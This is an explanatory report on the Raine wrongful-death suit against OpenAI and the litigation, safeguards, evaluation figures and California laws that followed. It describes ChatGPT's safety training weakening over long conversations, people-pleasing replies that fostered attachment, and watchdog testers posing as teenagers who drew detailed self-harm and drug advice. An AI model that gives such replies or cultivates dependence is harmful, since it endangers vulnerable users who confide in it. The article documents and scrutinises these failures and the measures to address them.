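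The Raines can use her distinction for their complaints about memory, age checks and the failure to end conversations. It will be harder to apply to ChatGPT's remarks about Adam's mother and brother, where the alleged defect is in the words. Their lawyers would have to argue that a design that rewarded agreement and attachment produced these replies, and that the words are therefore evidence of the defect. OpenAI could respond that any book or film also results from choices about how to hold an audience.

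Conway's ruling does not bind California courts, and she made it before hearing the evidence. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Sewell's mother and other families, so her ruling will not be reviewed on appeal. The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to coordinate the ChatGPT cases acknowledged "a paucity of appellate authority" on chatbots. A decision from California's appeals courts would settle more than another trial judge's ruling.

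Juries have been willing to blame technology companies for the design of their apps. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit claiming that their apps had harmed her mental health. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law. The Los Angeles case is more relevant to the Raines because the jury found against the companies even though they had pointed to other causes of the woman's distress.

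The comparison is limited because the Los Angeles case focused on features such as endless scrolling, which a jury can consider separately from what users post, while a chatbot's main feature is its replies. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* describes another defence in OpenAI's answer, based on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. OpenAI may struggle with this defence because ChatGPT composes its own replies, although the company could argue that they depend on the user's messages and on text that others wrote.

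### Terms of use and a 16-year-old

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*, drawing on NBC, reported that the terms also prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bypassing its protective measures. Users accept that they should not treat ChatGPT's replies as a substitute for professional advice.

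These terms are a weak contractual defence against a minor. California's Family Code lets people under 18 cancel most contracts they make, and if a minor dies, the heirs or personal representative can do so instead. OpenAI could reply that Adam accepted the benefits of the service and is therefore bound by its conditions. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument in disputes over websites. But his parents are also suing for their own loss, so the company would have to explain why terms he accepted should limit their rights.

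OpenAI can also use the terms as evidence that Adam misused the product. Misuse defeats a product claim only when the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that it expected some people to try. A California jury can also divide fault between the parties and reduce the damages to match, so Adam's conduct might lower an award without defeating the case. The jury would judge his conduct by the standard expected of a 16-year-old.

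It would help to settle this dispute to know whether Adam's parents consented to his account and what OpenAI did once ChatGPT's memory contained his age. His father at least knew that he used ChatGPT. If OpenAI had reason to believe Adam was 16 and kept serving him without checking for consent, its argument based on the consent rule would be weak.

### The memorial-service records

In September 2025, well before it filed its answer, OpenAI asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Edelson called the requests "despicable" and accused OpenAI of going after grieving parents.

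Some of this information is plainly relevant to OpenAI's defence. Teachers and coaches might know whether Adam had seemed at risk before he used ChatGPT, and whether he had asked anyone for help. The requests about the memorial services are much harder to justify. A eulogy may contain something about his life, but OpenAI could question people who knew him without asking for a recording of his family mourning. Requesting a list of mourners also gives friends reason to worry that attending a service could draw them into a lawsuit.

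OpenAI wrote in its December update that it seeks only information relevant to the case. It did not mention the memorial services.

Similar arguments have arisen in lawsuits over social media. Lawyers for teenagers and for the companies disagreed over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Once a company argues that something else caused the harm, the rest of a young person's life becomes potential evidence. This could deter some families from suing, including some with good claims.

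### The case up to December 2026

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve cases, including the Raines', be coordinated under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One judge manages the cases together so that lawyers don't have to argue the same points in several courts, but each family keeps its own claim.

OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it, but the Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped file the Raines' suit, was among the groups asking for coordination. Shared evidence saves money and reduces the risk of conflicting rulings, but a family that sued months before most of the others could lose time waiting for them. Murphy's order also paused all twelve cases until the court assigned a judge to run the proceeding. During the pause, the two sides still had to try to resolve disputes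 over evidence between themselves, but neither could ask for a ruling on them.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, told readers to expect more suits and asked them to reserve judgement while the facts emerged in court. By August the coordinated litigation, in which Microsoft is also a defendant, was before Judge Ethan Schulman. He approved four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned that he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

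The number of cases has risen quickly. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* counted 19 when the court chose the leadership team, and there were 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal. The increase gives the plaintiffs more chances to find internal documents that would help all of them, including the Raines. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT is defective, since publicity and organised law firms also bring in clients.

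Not every case over a death has joined the Californian proceeding. In April 2026 the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims. His decision concerned where and when the case should proceed, so it has little bearing on whether OpenAI is liable. However, a federal court could now rule on some of the same questions before Schulman's court does.

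On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the allegations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta. A state that challenges a company's business practices does not usually have to prove that those practices caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case.

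The Raines' case was still open in late 2026. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) said the families in the coordinated cases were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

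## The safeguards OpenAI announced

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about people who use ChatGPT during a mental-health crisis. The post referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and point people to a helpline. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as self-harm, were supposed to block any reply that broke the rules. OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let the reply through.

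OpenAI also had a small team that read conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others. The company could refer imminent threats to the police. It described no equivalent team for users who might hurt themselves, and said it did not refer those cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

OpenAI promised to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations and to have ChatGPT consider suicidal intent a user had expressed in an earlier chat. It also promised to make emergency services easier to reach and to introduce parental controls. It was exploring ways for users to contact someone they trust, and a network of licensed therapists they could reach through ChatGPT.

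### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it offers an answer that breaks the rules. The text the model responds to changes during a chat, but its parameters stay the same, so the training itself does not wear off.

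OpenAI did not explain the cause further, but the way language models work suggests several possibilities. A model bases each reply on its training and the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, the conversation includes many of the model's own replies, and the model tends to continue in the same way. If those replies have been intimate and agreeable, a sudden refusal becomes less likely. Short exchanges are also easier to train and test models on, so a model may have had little training on very long ones.

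A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Something a user said weeks ago may be missing from that text, or survive only as a brief note in the model's memory, so a new message may look harmless. Classifiers that judge messages one at a time have the same weakness. Nobody has shown which of these general explanations applied to Adam's conversations.

As its first remedy, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. In the company's tests, these models had followed safety rules more consistently. The switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen, but only if the software recognised the distress.

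### Parental controls

In the September post, OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them on 29 September with *Introducing parental controls* (2025). They work by linking a parent's ChatGPT account to a teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either person can send the invitation by email or text message, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent, so only one parent in a two-parent family gets the alerts.

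Linking the accounts automatically turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Only the parent can turn the filter off. The parent can also set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory, voice mode or image generation.

Most of these features are on by default, including memory, which the Raines' lawyers blame for deepening Adam's attachment to ChatGPT. Quiet hours are off by default. The default for using a teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models changed from off to on between an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, and the newer one.

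An alert about self-harm involves several steps:

1. Software looks for messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm.
2. Specially trained reviewers assess whether the teenager shows signs of acute distress.
3. If they think so, OpenAI notifies the parent by email, text message or push notification.
4. The notice briefly describes the type of concern and suggests where to find support.

The parent does not see the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript. The company warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some dangers. Alerts can take a few hours to start working after two accounts are linked.

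OpenAI expanded the alerts to parents in 2026. In July it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violent activity, according to an update on the Swedish edition of its launch post, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). In August it added alerts for some signs of disordered eating.

The alerts address Maria Raine's complaint that nothing warned her, at least for families who have linked their accounts. But a parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a study aid, as Adam's father did, has little reason to set up the controls.

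### Age prediction and the teen version

OpenAI's other approach, age prediction, does not depend on parents. In January 2026 the company began rolling out software that estimates whether a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate draws on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's later *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. The software can override the date of birth a user gave and is meant to apply the teenage settings when it is unsure.

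Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can keep using the restricted version or prove their age to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Classifying a teenager as an adult is the more dangerous mistake, and the teenager has little reason to report it. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would miss about 120,000 of every million teenagers. The system may have improved since. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but it would then have to ask more adults for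 selfies and IDs.

These errors would matter more if the adult version became more permissive. OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. Its own council of mental-health experts unanimously opposed the plan, and the company delayed it.

The rules for under-18s initially restricted content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI went further by introducing a separate version of the chatbot, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom the software judges to be under 18, is automatically given this version. It must not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds teenagers more often to take a break and that they are talking to an AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI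 debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The rules on attachment are probably the most relevant to Adam's case, because a model that followed them would not present itself as the one who truly saw him. But OpenAI's rules already banned encouraging self-harm when Adam was using ChatGPT, so stricter rules help only to the extent that the model follows them.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is roughly 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users LexisNexis reported in January 2026. The paper also estimates that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the two groups overlap.

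The estimate is rough because the conversations are so rare. Software that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people to the count. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and said the numbers might change significantly as its methods improved. The count also leaves out anyone who hides their intentions from the chatbot.

OpenAI published the estimates along with test results for an updated GPT-5. These are the results for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

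| What OpenAI measured | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real use | About 65% fewer fell short of its rules than before the changes | OpenAI's own estimate |
| 630 replies in difficult conversations | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | 91% followed its rules, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 | Automated grading |
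| Difficult long conversations | More than 95% reliability | OpenAI's own estimate |

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most useful for the Raines' case because Adam used that model and human judges assessed the replies. But a 52 per cent reduction does not show how many bad answers remained. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of replies across the mental-health topics. That is far from complete agreement, since two people guessing at random could agree about half the time if the only choices were "desirable" and "undesirable".

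OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce failures, so the 9 per cent failure rate in the automated test is not the rate in ordinary use. The test result is still uncomfortable, because a single bad reply about suicide could do great harm. The result for long conversations looks much better than GPT-4o's 73.5 per cent in the test the Raines' lawyers cite, but the two tests may not have been equally hard.

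The company also wrote the definition of a good reply, although clinicians reviewed it. An outside group might judge the same conversations differently.

### Independent tests

Outside tests have been less encouraging, although they are older. *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds in 2025. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed, personalised advice on drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

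ChatGPT would have scored well on a test that counted only warnings. Annika Schoene tested the paid version of ChatGPT for Hill's article and found a similar failure.

Both tests examined versions of ChatGPT from before the teen version, so they can't show whether it works. OpenAI has started to include evaluations for under-18s in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Outsiders can now see more results, but the company is still testing its own product. A more convincing study would have independent researchers use teenage accounts for weeks, because long use brings on the failure OpenAI admitted to.

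### Objections and OpenAI's replies

The simplest objection to the parental controls is that a teenager can refuse them. If a teenager unlinks an account, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote of "encouraging engagement from families", a phrase that leaves unclear how many had linked accounts.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the teen version is meant to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". That is a good answer about ChatGPT's replies but a poor one about alerts, because without those controls OpenAI has no linked parent to notify.

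When OpenAI launched the alerts, it conceded that some might be false alarms, but thought this better than staying silent. That is plainly right for one frightened family, but among millions of teenagers, some will stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expect their parents to be alerted, including a few whose home life is part of the problem. Human reviewers should reduce false alarms, but to do so they have to read what a teenager believed was private.

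OpenAI shares as little as possible with parents to protect the teenager's privacy, which leaves parents to start a difficult conversation with only a general description of the danger. At the launch, the company was still working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. A month earlier, it had said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because of privacy.

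Age checks raise another privacy problem because they affect adults who have done nothing to cause concern. The trade publication Biometric Update pointed out that appeals under the newly named "age prediction" system still rely on traditional selfie biometrics.

Parental controls don't protect adults, who also confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that the company introduced that May. An adult can nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and reviewers detect a serious concern about suicide. Making the feature optional respects adults' right to privacy, but the most isolated people may have nobody to nominate.

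Some critics think a better safeguard would be to keep children away from chatbots that act as companions. Axios quoted Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying that these products "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency". Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, replied that teenagers without a safe version would use a less safe one. She is probably right that many would, but that is a reason to make the teen version safe and doesn't show that OpenAI has.

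### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had become attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026.

The retirement was close to what Matthew Raine had asked for in the Senate, but OpenAI (2026) did not present it as a safety measure. It said that newer models had taken on the qualities people liked and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, outside developers could still build the model into their own products through the company's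 API.

### California's new laws

OpenAI introduced most of these measures voluntarily, though under pressure. In September 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the company he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effect on children and teenagers, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. OpenAI says it consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the parental controls.

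Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). According to CalMatters (2025), the law covers ChatGPT.

Companies must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If companies know a user is a minor, they must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and, during continued use, remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

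The duty to prevent harmful content is closer to the failure Adam's parents allege than the duty to refer people to crisis services. From July 2027 companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but that number will not cover what the chatbot wrote after a referral. The law, which Steyer called "basically a Nothing Burger", does not require companies to alert parents, and its protections for minors apply only when a company knows the user's age.

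A second law, SB 1119, goes further. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and lawmakers named it after Adam. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Companies that fail to act could be liable. A version of the bill from before final passage, California Legislature's *SB 1119*, also provided for independent child-safety audits, similar to the outside monitoring the Raines want the court to order.

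OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools. The company already alerted parents with linked accounts, so part of the law matched its existing practice. The harder cases will be teenagers who have no linked parent or whom the software misclassifies as adults, because a company can't easily alert a parent it doesn't know about.
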